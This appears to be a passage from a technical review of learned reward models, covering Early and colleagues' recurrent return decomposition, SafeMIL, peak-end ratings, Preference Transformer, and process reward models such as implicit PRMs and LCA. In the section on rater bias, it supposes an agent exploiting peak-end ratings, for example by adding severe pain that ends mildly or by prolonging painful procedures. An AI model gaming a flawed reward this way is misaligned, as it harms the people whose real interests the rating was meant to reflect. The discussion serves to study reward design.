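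Early and colleagues trained agents on the rewards from the three recurrent networks, adding the hidden state to what the agents observed. They trained the agents for 400 episodes in the navigation tasks and 800 in Lunar Lander, then scored their behaviour using the true rewards. Two comparison groups trained on the true rewards, but only one of them saw the true hidden state. No agents were trained on the memoryless network's rewards.

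Agents that could not see the hidden state did poorly, even with the true rewards. Of the learned models, the network with the skip connection produced the best agents. Their performance came closest to that of agents given both the true rewards and the hidden state, and exceeded it on Timer and Lunar Lander.

The form of the hidden state is a plausible reason for the Timer result. The true hidden state counts steps up to 100, while the coordinates next to it stay between 0 and 1. An LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, and the learned one spaces time steps furthest apart around step 50, when the agent needs to act. An earlier version of the paper reports that the plain instance-space LSTM also led to better agents on Timer than the true rewards did. Its reward error on Timer was no lower than the memoryless network's, so reward error does not reliably predict how useful a model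 will be.

Early and colleagues broke the Lunar Lander results down by type of reward. Agents trained with any of the three networks learned to collect the maximum of 49 points on the pad, although those with the embedding-space LSTM took much longer. After take-off, agents trained with the skip-connection network earned up to about 200 points in the hover zone, while those trained with the other two almost never earned any. One of those two networks had the lowest return error, yet its agents failed to learn the second half of the task.

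As with the potential on the hill, false rewards that cancel out when summed over a trajectory do not fully cancel for an agent that discounts future rewards. Large false rewards also make it harder for the agent to learn which actions helped.

The agents with the skip connection did better than those with the true rewards on every part of the Lunar Lander task, especially hovering. A map of the learned rewards suggests some reasons. The true reward is the same everywhere in the hover zone, but the model gives more for the upper half, where a craft with an unsteady policy is less likely to sink out of the zone. The model also gives slightly negative rewards near the sides of the screen, where an episode can end early, and intermediate rewards between the pad and the hover zone, which lead the craft upwards. These differences from the true reward function count towards the reward error even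 if they help the agents.

Early and colleagues suggest that both the learned hidden state and the learned rewards contributed. Training agents on the true rewards with the learned hidden state would have helped to separate the two, but they did not test that combination. The comparison is also uneven because the agents with true rewards had to find the hover zone from scratch within 800 episodes, while the reward model had already learned from thousands of trajectories by agents of the same kind. Its map may reflect where successful craft tended to fly.

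### Swapped labels

To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped return labels between trajectories, which keeps the overall distribution of labels the same and produces no impossible scores. They varied the share of swapped labels from none to half, with three runs per setting, and left out Lunar Lander because a single model could take up to eight hours to train. The network with the skip connection remained the most accurate in most cases. At least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before it did as badly as the memoryless network with perfect labels, except on reward error in Timer. They attribute this exception to Timer's mixture of positive and negative rewards. The two networks' reward errors were also closer on Timer even without noise, where the memoryless network's error was three times as high, compared with 25 times on Charger.

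A memoryless network that can't represent the task is a low bar, but random swaps are also a mild kind of noise. If a share $p$ of the labels goes to other trajectories at random, a trajectory with return $G$ has on average the label

$$(1-p)\,G+p\,\bar G$$

where $\bar G$ is the average return. With 30% swapped and plenty of data, the fitted returns therefore shrink towards the average by 30%. The return error rises, yet the trajectories stay in the same order, and when all episodes have the same length, so do the policies. A judge who consistently overlooks slow starts or overrates flashy finishes would change the order, and more data would not correct it. The noise tests measured prediction errors only, so they also leave open how much an agent would suffer.

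Early and colleagues acknowledge that human labels would differ in other ways too. People find it easier to compare two trajectories or to call one good or bad than to give an exact return, and they would label far fewer than the roughly 4,000 trajectories used to train each navigation model. Early and colleagues also think that retraining the reward models as the agents improve could improve results. They left tests with human scores and with camera images for future work.

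### Later uses of the same idea

Two later papers combine multiple instance learning with step scores in other settings, but neither repeats these experiments. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the combination to language models' reasoning and uses a maximum instead of the sum. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) keeps the sum but uses it to learn how risky each step is.

The learner is given 50 trajectories that earn high returns but break a safety rule, such as a speed limit, and 200 unlabelled trajectories, some safe and some not. It is not given rewards or costs for single steps. A network assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1, and a trajectory's cost is the discounted sum of its step costs. A bag here is a group of $K$ trajectories, and its score is the average cost of those trajectories. Training pushes the scores of bags drawn from the unsafe trajectories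 above those of bags drawn from the unlabelled ones.

Large bags make this comparison more reliable. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, a bag of $K$ of them contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha=0.3$, that is 30% for a single trajectory and 97% for a bag of ten. Burnwal and colleagues prove that the unsafe bag has the higher cost with the same probability if all unsafe trajectories have about the same cost.

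The agent then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high predicted cost. On three simulated robots with speed limits, it kept costs lower than four other methods did, without losing performance. This is good evidence for the predicted totals but little evidence for the predicted costs of single steps, because a trajectory's weight depends only on the sum of those costs. Errors that cancel within a trajectory would not affect what the agent learns.

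## Ratings and comparisons that are not plain sums

Early and colleagues got their return labels from a program that added up the true step rewards, but human raters may not add anything up. If a rater remembers one bad moment and forgets how long the rest lasted, no fixed step values will add up to that rater's scores.

### How people judge an experience afterwards

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested this with cold water. In the short trial, 32 students each held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but less so for most of them. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the two to repeat. Anyone who added up the discomfort would choose the short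 trial, since the long one contained all the same pain plus some more, but 22 of the 32 students chose the long one.

During both trials the students reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in both trials. It fell by 2.65 in the last 30 seconds of the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 6 chose the short trial and 5 the long one.

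This fits the peak-end rule, under which people judge an experience by roughly the average of its most intense and last moments. The rule implies duration neglect, where the length of the experience has little effect on the judgement. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but this hardly affected their choice.

The samples were small. In a repeat of the experiment without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial, and coin tosses would produce a majority at least that large about one time in 20. But Kahneman and colleagues also describe studies with the same pattern in other settings. In one, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. Their worst and last ratings predicted their later judgements well, while the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect. Doctors' and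 nurses' judgements of the patients' overall discomfort followed the same pattern.

In another study, participants read ratings of someone else's discomfort, supposedly taken every five minutes. They judged 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the fourth rating only adds five minutes of discomfort. The peak and final ratings explained 94% of the variance in their judgements, and duration explained only another 3%. The results for observers are the most relevant to reward models, because a person who scores a robot is also an observer.

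Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the available studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a large and robust peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of duration or of the beginning. But Kahneman and colleagues list limits to the rule. They think duration matters when an experience is much longer or shorter than expected, and they cite evidence that people also respond to how fast things improve or get worse. If hopes end in disappointment, the earlier pleasure may not count at all.

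### A rater who averages the worst and last moments

Suppose each step is either severe pain P, which feels like −8, or mild pain M, which feels like −2. A rater scores each trajectory by the average of its worst and last steps, so P followed by M gets (−8 − 2)/2 = −5. The table compares these ratings with the best memoryless sum and with a sum whose step rewards can depend on earlier steps.

| Trajectory | Rating | Memoryless sum | History-dependent sum |
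|---|---|---|---|
| P | −8 | −6.33 | −8 |
| M | −2 | −0.33 | −2 |
| P, M | −5 | −6.33 − 0.33 = −6.67 | −8 + 3 = −5 |

The memoryless model misses every rating by 1.67. It underestimates both kinds of pain because the two together get a better rating than P alone. The history-dependent model fits exactly by giving M a reward of +3 when it follows P, which is the rating of P followed by M minus the rating of P alone. Its hidden state needs only two numbers, the pain at the worst moment so far and the pain at the latest one. It also gives P a reward of −6 when it follows M, so M followed by P gets −8.

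An agent trained on the history-dependent rewards would add mild pain after severe pain, as the students did. With the memoryless rewards, it would stop after P, because M has a slightly negative reward. The sign of M's reward depends on the mix of the data, however. If the rater scores "P, M" three times as often as P alone or M alone, the best fit gives M a reward of +0.14. The agent would then prolong mild pain for as long as it could, whether or not severe pain came first.

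### Summed rewards in a model of choices

Raters often compare two clips instead of scoring one. Christiano and colleagues (2017) fitted step rewards to such choices by putting the sums into a logistic model. If $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^0$ are two clips, the predicted probability that the rater prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)+\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)\big)}$$

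The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first trajectory to the second is the sigmoid of the first's predicted return minus the second's. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the rater's choices.

The update raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the rater's choice, and lowers the reward of every step in the other clip by the same amount. Suppose a rater prefers AAB to BCC, all rewards start at zero and the learning rate is 0.05. Then A's reward rises by 0.05, C's falls by 0.05, and B's stays at zero because B occurs once in each clip.

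Comparisons contain less information than return labels because they depend only on differences between totals. AAB differs from ABC by one A in place of one C, and ABC differs from BCC in the same way. Even if we knew the rater's choice probabilities exactly, comparisons among these three trajectories would determine only that A is worth 3 more than C. They would leave B's reward undetermined, whereas return labels at least relate it to the other two. Comparisons with AAA would also determine the difference between A and B. They still wouldn't determine all three rewards, as the return label on AAA did, because adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length.

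The scale of the rewards is also harder to learn. A single choice shows only which clip the rater prefers, so the size of the difference has to be estimated from how often raters choose the worse clip. If a rater never makes mistakes, their choices give no information about the size, and multiplying all the rewards by 10 would fit those choices even better.

Comparisons can also hide that the rater isn't adding. The rater who averages the worst and last moments prefers M to "P, M" and prefers "P, M" to P. A memoryless sum fits both preferences perfectly with a negative reward for P and a positive one for M. With return labels, the designer would have seen errors of 1.67. With these comparisons there is no error, and the agent learns that mild pain is good. Comparing M with "M, M" would reveal the problem, because this rater would call it a tie.

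Burnwal and colleagues use the same logistic model in SafeMIL to compare a bag of unsafe trajectories with a bag of unlabelled ones. The agent imitates each unlabelled trajectory with a weight of $\exp(-\text{cost}/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a positive setting. For trajectories of equal length, an unknown constant added to the cost is harmless because it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

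To save computation, Burnwal and colleagues fill the bags with fragments of trajectories. On a simulated swimmer with a speed limit, agents trained on fragments of 1, 5 and 10 steps were about equally safe. Because one-step fragments worked about as well as longer ones without any summing within a trajectory, this task hardly tests whether the method can divide a trajectory's cost among its steps. A variant that weights each step by 1 minus its own predicted cost gives more direct evidence about the step costs. On two tasks, its agents were about as safe and successful as those trained with trajectory weights. In all these tests, a simulator's cost function, not human judgement, determined which trajectories were unsafe.

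### Preference Transformer

A model can also allow some steps to count more than others. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, keep the logistic model but replace each plain sum with a weighted one:

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t,\qquad w_t=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_t)}{\sum_{u=1}^{H}\exp(q_i\cdot k_u)}$$

Here $H$ is the length of the clip. A transformer computes the step reward $\hat r_t$ from the steps up to $t$, so the reward can depend on history. It also computes a query vector $q_t$ and a key vector $k_t$ for each step. The products of queries and keys determine the weights, which depend on the whole clip and add up to 1. Like conjunctive pooling, the model scores each step before applying the weights.

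The weighted sum can represent the rater who averages the worst and last moments. It fits all three ratings exactly with rewards of −8 for P and −2 for M and weights of ½ each in "P, M", so M no longer needs a positive reward after P. But the model could fit the ratings equally well with a weight of ¾ for P, a weight of ¼ for M, and a reward of +4 for M after P. The rating for "P, M" would still be ¾ × (−8) + ¼ × 4 = −5.

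Kim and colleagues train the agent on $\hat r_t$ without the weights, so the agent maximises a different quantity from the one fitted to the rater's choices. With rewards of −8 and −2, the agent would stop after P, although the rater prefers "P, M".

The researchers themselves compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per task, and they trained agents on fixed collections of recorded behaviour. They tested Preference Transformer against a memoryless sum and against a plain sum that uses the LSTM from Early and colleagues. Each score in the table is an average over a group of four tasks, with eight runs per task. For the mazes and the walking and hopping robots, a score of 100 is expert level. For the robot arms, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

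| Tasks | True rewards | Memoryless sum | LSTM sum | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arms | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer did best in every group, and by far the best in the mazes. Its weights rose sharply at moments such as a turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over. But it differs from the LSTM model in both the weights and the type of network, so the scores don't show how much the weights contributed. A hopping robot also learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons but failed to learn it with a memoryless reward. This is evidence for history-dependent rewards rather than for the weights, since the model has to track how far the robot has rotated.

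Kim and colleagues also replaced the human rater with a program that chose the clip with the larger sum of true rewards. The two plain-sum models did better with this program than with people on some of the easier tasks, and the program's choices often differed from those of the human raters. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with such programs can be misleading. Early and colleagues' results also rely on labels from a program, so they should be read with caution. But the disagreement doesn't prove that people don't add up rewards, because they may value single steps differently from the program, for instance by giving credit to a robot that faces the right way before it has moved.

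### Delayed rewards with other formulas

*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applies nearly the same weighted sum to numerical labels. The weights add up to the number of steps instead of 1, so equal weights give a plain sum. Training minimises the squared error between the weighted sum and the label.

They tested the model on simulated robots that receive one label at the end of each segment of an episode. If $r_t$ are the hidden step rewards and $n$ is the length of the segment, the labels besides the plain sum are

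$$\sum_t |r_t|\,r_t,\qquad \Big|\sum_t r_t\Big|\sum_t r_t,\qquad \sum_t \frac{n\,e^{\beta r_t}}{\sum_u e^{\beta r_u}}\,r_t$$

Tang and colleagues call them SumSquare, SquareSum and Max. Max is a smooth version of $n$ times the maximum, with $\beta=3$. The table gives the labels for two segments of two steps each.

| Label | Rewards 1 and 1 | Rewards 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 |
| SumSquare | 2 | 4 |
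| SquareSum | 4 | 4 |
| Max | 2 | 3.99 |

The next table compares agents on Ant, a four-legged robot, with segments of 25 to 200 steps. The summed transformer, from *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (2025), assumes that the label is a plain sum. Scores are averages over three runs and are relative to the largest possible label, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Label | Randomised return decomposition | Summed transformer | Weighted transformer |
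|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| SumSquare | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| SquareSum | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Max | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

When the label is a sum, the weighted model performs almost as well as a plain summed model, and its weights stay close to 1. With Max labels, the weights are largest at the steps with the highest rewards.

The SumSquare label is a plain sum in which each step has the memoryless value $|r_t|\,r_t$, so a summed reward model could represent it exactly. The weighted model's advantage on SumSquare must therefore have a cause other than the one Tang and colleagues give, which is that the other methods assume a plain sum. On Max, the difference between the two transformers is smaller than the variation between runs.

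SquareSum, which labels each segment with the square of its total, gives the best evidence for the weighted model. One more point raises the label by 1 if the total is 0 but by 21 if the total is 10, so no fixed step value can fit both cases. The weighted model scored 0.20, about twice as high as the summed transformer but still far from the maximum. All these labels come from formulas the researchers chose, not from human ratings.

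### One rating for a whole conversation

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies a summed model to real human ratings of dialogue. The study used 1,656 recorded video conversations, averaging 31 minutes, after which participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to score each turn from the text of the conversation so far, with the sum of the scores as the predicted rating. They fitted the sum by randomised return decomposition, using a sample of turns from each conversation.

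The best version had a return error of 172, compared with 245 for a model that always predicts the average rating. In rating points, the typical errors were 13.1 and 15.7. RUDDER and uniform redistribution did worse than the constant prediction, with return errors of 286 and 394.

The turn scores were nearly flat. Lee and colleagues compared them with the listener's facial expression, as judged by an image classifier. Turns that met with a positive expression scored only 0.007 higher on average than other turns. When people read the same kind of text and predicted whether the listener would feel positive, the difference was 0.087. The penalty on uneven rewards that comes from sampling, together with the small number of ratings for so many turns, is a more likely cause than a lack of memory, which can't explain the flat scores because the model reads the earlier conversation.

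Lee and colleagues then added a second loss, which pulls each turn's score towards 1 if the listener's expression is positive and towards 0 otherwise. The difference rose to 0.063, while the return error hardly changed, at 177. They trained the language model LLAMA-2 with each reward model and asked crowd workers which replies met various criteria. The table gives the percentage that did.

| Replies from | Positive | Would use again | Sensible |
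|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA-2 without this training | 26.7 | 28.0 | 80.3 |
| Trained on the decomposed ratings | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69.0 |
| Trained on facial expressions | 25.3 | 26.0 | 90.0 |
| Trained on both | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.7 |
| The human speaker | 16.3 | 17.3 | 85.3 |

Training on the decomposed ratings alone made LLAMA-2 worse on all eight criteria, although that reward model predicted the ratings best. Adding facial expressions made the language model better than the original LLAMA-2 on all eight, though only slightly on some. These results come from a single training run. The human speakers' low scores also raise doubts about the measure, since crowd workers who read a single reply may prefer a chatty answer to the short acknowledgements that are normal in speech.

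The study doesn't show whether people's ratings of conversations are sums. Lee and colleagues didn't compare the sum with a weighted model, and peak-end ratings would also be hard to fit from so few labels.

### Whether to reproduce a rater's bias

If a rating reflects a bias, a model that predicts ratings perfectly can pass the bias on to the agent. For the rater who averages the worst and last moments, two models fit all the ratings but lead the agent to opposite choices, so the ratings alone can't settle which model to use. The history-dependent sum gives M a reward of +3 after P, so the agent adds mild pain. The weighted model can give M a reward of −2 and put the bias into the weights, which the agent never sees, so the agent stops.

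Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the long trial as a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep a hand in the slowly warming water.

An agent could exploit such a mistake. Ten P steps followed by one M get a rating of −5, while a single P gets −8. An agent that maximised the ratings would therefore choose ten times as much severe pain if it could end on a milder moment. It would also have no reason to shorten a long and painful procedure.

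However, the memory may matter in its own right. Kahneman and colleagues point out that a patient's memory of a treatment can affect whether the patient follows medical advice later. They ask whether a doctor should be allowed to prolong a procedure with milder pain only to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but their results suggest that most patients who had experienced both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. People usually consider a choice based on experience better informed than one based on a description. Kahneman and colleagues think there may be no simple answer to which preference should count.

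Giving extra weight to a few moments is not always a bias either. Tang and colleagues cite research on firefighters, pilots and emergency medical staff, who concentrate on the critical moments that decide an outcome. A near-collision should ruin a flight's score however smooth the rest was, but in a plain sum enough smooth hours would make up for it. Adjusting the ratings to fit a sum would remove this judgement along with any mistakes.

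Changing how people give ratings may work better than correcting the ratings afterwards. Telling raters how long an episode lasted may not be enough, since most of the students could tell which trial was longer and still ignored its length. Ratings given during the experience, like the students' reports of discomfort, would count every moment, but people would again have to label each step. Rating short clips is a compromise. If people rate ten painful moments separately, all ten count towards the total, but no single clip shows anything that takes longer to develop, such as a second backflip.

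## Step scores for language models trained on final outcomes

If a language model drops a minus sign in the third step of a ten-step mathematical solution, the final answer is usually wrong even if the other nine steps are correct. A program can easily check the final answer against a key, so outcome labels are plentiful. Researchers hope that a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps, can learn from outcome labels where the reasoning went wrong.

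### Finding the first error

The usual target is the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that after an error it may be unclear what makes a step correct. For example, a step may divide correctly by a number that an earlier mistake produced.

Human annotators have marked the first error in about 40,000 solutions for the PRM800K data set, but such work is expensive. The Math-Shepherd method instead estimates step labels by having a language model write several continuations from each step. A step counts as good if any of its continuations reaches the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, this takes 80 generated solutions for each problem. The labels are also unreliable, because a model may recover from a wrong step or, on a hard problem, fail after a correct one.

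Most of the results below come from ProcessBench, a benchmark of about 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. The problems come from four sets, from the fairly easy GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds exactly the first error, and $b$ the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The benchmark's score is

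$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

and researchers usually multiply it by 100. A model can't do well by accepting everything. One Math-Shepherd model accepted 91.3% of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH but found only 4.2% of the first errors, so its score was about 8.

The other common test is best-of-N, in which a language model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks one. This measures how well the reward model chooses answers, but the model may choose well without locating any errors.

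### Log-probability ratios that add up

A summed reward model can use outcome labels directly. SPA-RL, a 2025 method for language-model agents, fits a contribution for each step so that the contributions add up to the agent's final result.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get the sum from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. They start with two copies of the same model, keep one fixed as a reference and train the other. The reward for a response $y$ is

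$$r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_i\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the trained copy and the reference, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or part of a word), and $y_{<i}$ is the text before it. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A step's reward is the sum of its tokens' contributions. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues use, a token that is twice as likely under the trained copy as under the reference contributes $0.05 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.035$.

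Training needs only outcome labels. In the version with a cross-entropy loss, the sigmoid of $r_\theta(y)$ is the predicted probability that the final answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues call the trained model an implicit process reward model, because it provides step rewards despite being trained only to score whole responses. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) groups it with other methods that do not require step labels as input, such as FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer was correct.

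Let $q_t$ be the sum of the rewards up to the end of step $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

where the expectation covers all the ways in which the reference model might continue the first $t$ steps. Other summed models with a memory can divide a correct return among the steps in many ways. Here the totals of all complete responses determine every $q_t$, because the probabilities under each copy must add up to 1.

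However, the equation describes only the model's own predictions. It holds even before training, when the two copies are identical and every reward is zero. Also, $q_t$ is not an ordinary average of the future totals, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as an exact expectation. Suppose half the continuations from some point are right, with a total of 0, and half are wrong, with a total of −1. The ordinary average is −0.5, but $q_t$ is 0.05 × log 0.5 = −0.035. A step that reduces the chance of success from certainty to one half therefore lowers $q_t$ by only 0.035, while a step that reduces it from certainty to zero lowers $q_t$ by 1. The model learns how much a step hurts the reference model's chance of success, which is related to, but not the same as, whether the step is correct.

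Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. In best-of-N tests on competition problems, the implicit models outperformed their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. Collecting the sampled labels for Math-Shepherd had taken 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome model, and adding those labels to the implicit models' training did not improve them further. The cross-entropy version still helped with only one solution per problem. Yuan and colleagues fitted the step rewards as a sum, but in all these tests they ranked responses by their lowest step reward.

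Later tests were less favourable. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a newer base model, Qwen3-4B. It scored 26.7 on ProcessBench when trained on 3,200 labelled solutions and 41.5 when trained on 197,000. SCAN, a method that cleans up sampled step labels, scored 61.7 with the same base model. In best-of-8 tests, the larger implicit model picked a correct answer for 68.8% of problems, only one percentage point more than taking the most common answer.

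### Prefixes as instances

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* replaces the sum with the standard assumption of multiple instance learning, that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. The bag is a solution and the instances are its prefixes, so the third instance is the problem together with the first three steps. A prefix is positive (label 1) if it contains an error and has the label 0 otherwise. A four-step solution that goes wrong in the second step has the prefix labels 0, 1, 1, 1, and their maximum, 1, is the label of the whole solution. Training uses only whether the final answer was wrong.

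The trained model, LCA (learnable credit assignment), reads a solution once and gives an error probability after each step. In one example, the problem is to find the least possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The solution factorises 84 correctly in its first two steps, then uses 2 twice in the third. The error probabilities for the four steps are 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94.

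Pooling these probabilities by taking their maximum, the seemingly natural choice, failed in a preliminary experiment. The model's predictions for wrong solutions stayed near zero until the last prefix and then rose sharply. Its ability to find errors improved at first and then collapsed. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so a model can fit every outcome label by scoring that prefix correctly and all the others 0. For the solution with an error in step 2, the scores 0, 0, 0, 1 have the same maximum as the true labels. With the maximum, the error signal also reaches only the highest-scoring prefix, so training does not correct the other scores.

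### Softmax-weighted-sum pooling

LCA uses a weighted sum of the error probabilities instead, with larger weights for higher probabilities:

$$\hat p=\sum_{t=1}^T w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^T e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how uneven the weights are. As it falls towards zero, the pooled score approaches the maximum, and as it rises, the pooled score approaches the mean. For example, the error scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.40. They pool to 0.54 at a temperature of 1 and to 0.90 at a temperature of 0.1, where nearly all the weight falls on the last score.

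The next table applies this to a four-step wrong solution. Its outcome label is 1, so a lower pooled score means a higher loss.

| Prefix scores | Maximum | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

If the error is in step 2, the first row is correct and the second is the collapsed solution. A temperature of 1 penalises the collapse heavily, while a temperature of 0.2 penalises it only slightly. But if the error is in the last step, the second row is correct, and a high temperature pushes the model towards marking correct earlier steps as wrong.

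*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proves that the true labels are the best solution if the temperature is low enough. The theorem assumes that there is a constant $M$ such that, for every set $S$ of correct prefixes that occurs with positive probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong solution containing a prefix from }S)}{P(\text{correct solution containing a prefix from }S)}\le M$$

Then, if $\alpha$ is small enough, only the true prefix labels minimise the expected cross-entropy, ignoring prefixes that never occur. By a second theorem, if a sequence of models approaches the lowest possible loss, its predictions converge in probability to the true labels. Neither theorem guarantees that training on finite data will find this minimum.

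The temperature has to be lower when correct prefixes occur mostly in wrong solutions. For example, a correct first step might occur in four-step solutions, some correct throughout and others with an error only in step 4. If the step occurs in wrong solutions more than about 1.3 times as often as in correct ones, then at a temperature of 1, raising its error score slightly above zero reduces the total loss, so the true labels are no longer optimal. At a temperature of 0.2, raising the score slightly never reduces the loss.

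Hard problems can violate the assumption, which *The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls mild. If the model that wrote the training data never solves a problem, the correct opening steps of its attempts appear only in wrong solutions. The network then can't learn from the labels that those steps are correct, unless it has learned to recognise similar steps in other problems.

The program also treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. With scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at a temperature of 1, the prefixes receive shares of 0.23, 0.26 and 0.51 of the error signal. The full gradient would give 0.13, 0.17 and 0.70, because raising a score also raises its weight. This would make an early wrong guess reinforce itself. In a test at a temperature of 0.2, holding the weights constant raised the ProcessBench score from 62.5 to 64.3.

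### How well the pooled models find errors

For the main comparison, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trained LCA on 445,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd data set, using only the outcome labels. The table gives average ProcessBench scores for two base models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the percentage of competition problems solved in best-of-N tests with the larger models, averaged over three models that wrote the solutions and over N = 8, 32 and 64. Math-Shepherd, SCAN, OmegaPRM and PQM rely on sampled continuations.

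| Method | Errors, 3B | Errors, 7B | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit model | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| SCAN | 25.9 | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| OmegaPRM | 25.3 | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| LCA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| Most common answer | – | – | 50.2 |

LCA has the highest average in every column, but it misses most errors on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the larger LCA model found the first error in 11.3% of the flawed solutions. LCA's advantage in best-of-N was large for a weak solution writer, which reached 35.4% with LCA and 22.8% with the most common of 64 answers, but small for the strongest writer, which reached 71.4% and 70.6%. The training used no step labels, but the temperature of 1 was the setting that scored best on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which has step labels.

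Another experiment compared pooling functions on cleaner labels, using 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of which contained an error. Each bag label indicated whether a human annotator had found any mistake in the solution. With a temperature of 0.2 and Qwen3-4B as the base model, softmax-weighted-sum pooling scored 64.3. It outperformed mean, embedding, attention and conjunctive pooling, and nearly matched a model trained on all the step labels. Conjunctive pooling labelled instances best in Jang and Kwon's experiments on digit images, but that advantage does not seem to carry over to nested prefixes. The comparison did not include a plain sum.

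Flawed solutions also sometimes reach the right answer and get labeled "correct". To imitate this, the researchers replaced 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones and kept the label "correct". The score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. On questions from 14 fields, including law and physics, LCA scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on step labels. The best temperature for these questions was 0.03, so a designer can't simply reuse a value from another task.

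Reasoning that corrects itself is harder to score, because a prefix with an error can still lead to a sound solution if the model writes "wait, that is wrong" and fixes its mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes removing the retracted steps before scoring each prefix, but does not test this.

### Does a sum give every step equal credit?

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* criticises additive methods, including the implicit model, for giving every step equal credit. According to the paper, they therefore can't distinguish a wrong step from the correct steps before it. Every step in a trajectory does receive the same error signal, but a step's score also depends on the other trajectories that contain it.

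For example, if a correct setup step is followed equally often by a right calculation and a wrong one, the updates to the setup step's score largely cancel, while the scores of the two calculations move apart. If the wrong calculation nearly always followed, the setup step would receive much of the penalty for the wrong answers, but LCA also has trouble with such data.

If each step's score ignores the rest of the solution, enough good steps can outweigh an error in a plain sum. But a language model's score for a step can depend on the earlier steps, so the model can give −1 to the first error and 0 to all other steps. The sum is then 0 for a correct solution and −1 for a flawed one.

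The results also contradict the strong form of the criticism. With the 3B base model, the implicit method found 41.1% of the first errors on GSM8K and accepted 82.4% of the correct solutions, for a score of 54.8. LCA scored 48.4. With the 7B model, the implicit method scored 25.1 on Omni-MATH and LCA scored 19.9. Equal scores for every step could not produce these results, except where the first error is in the first step.

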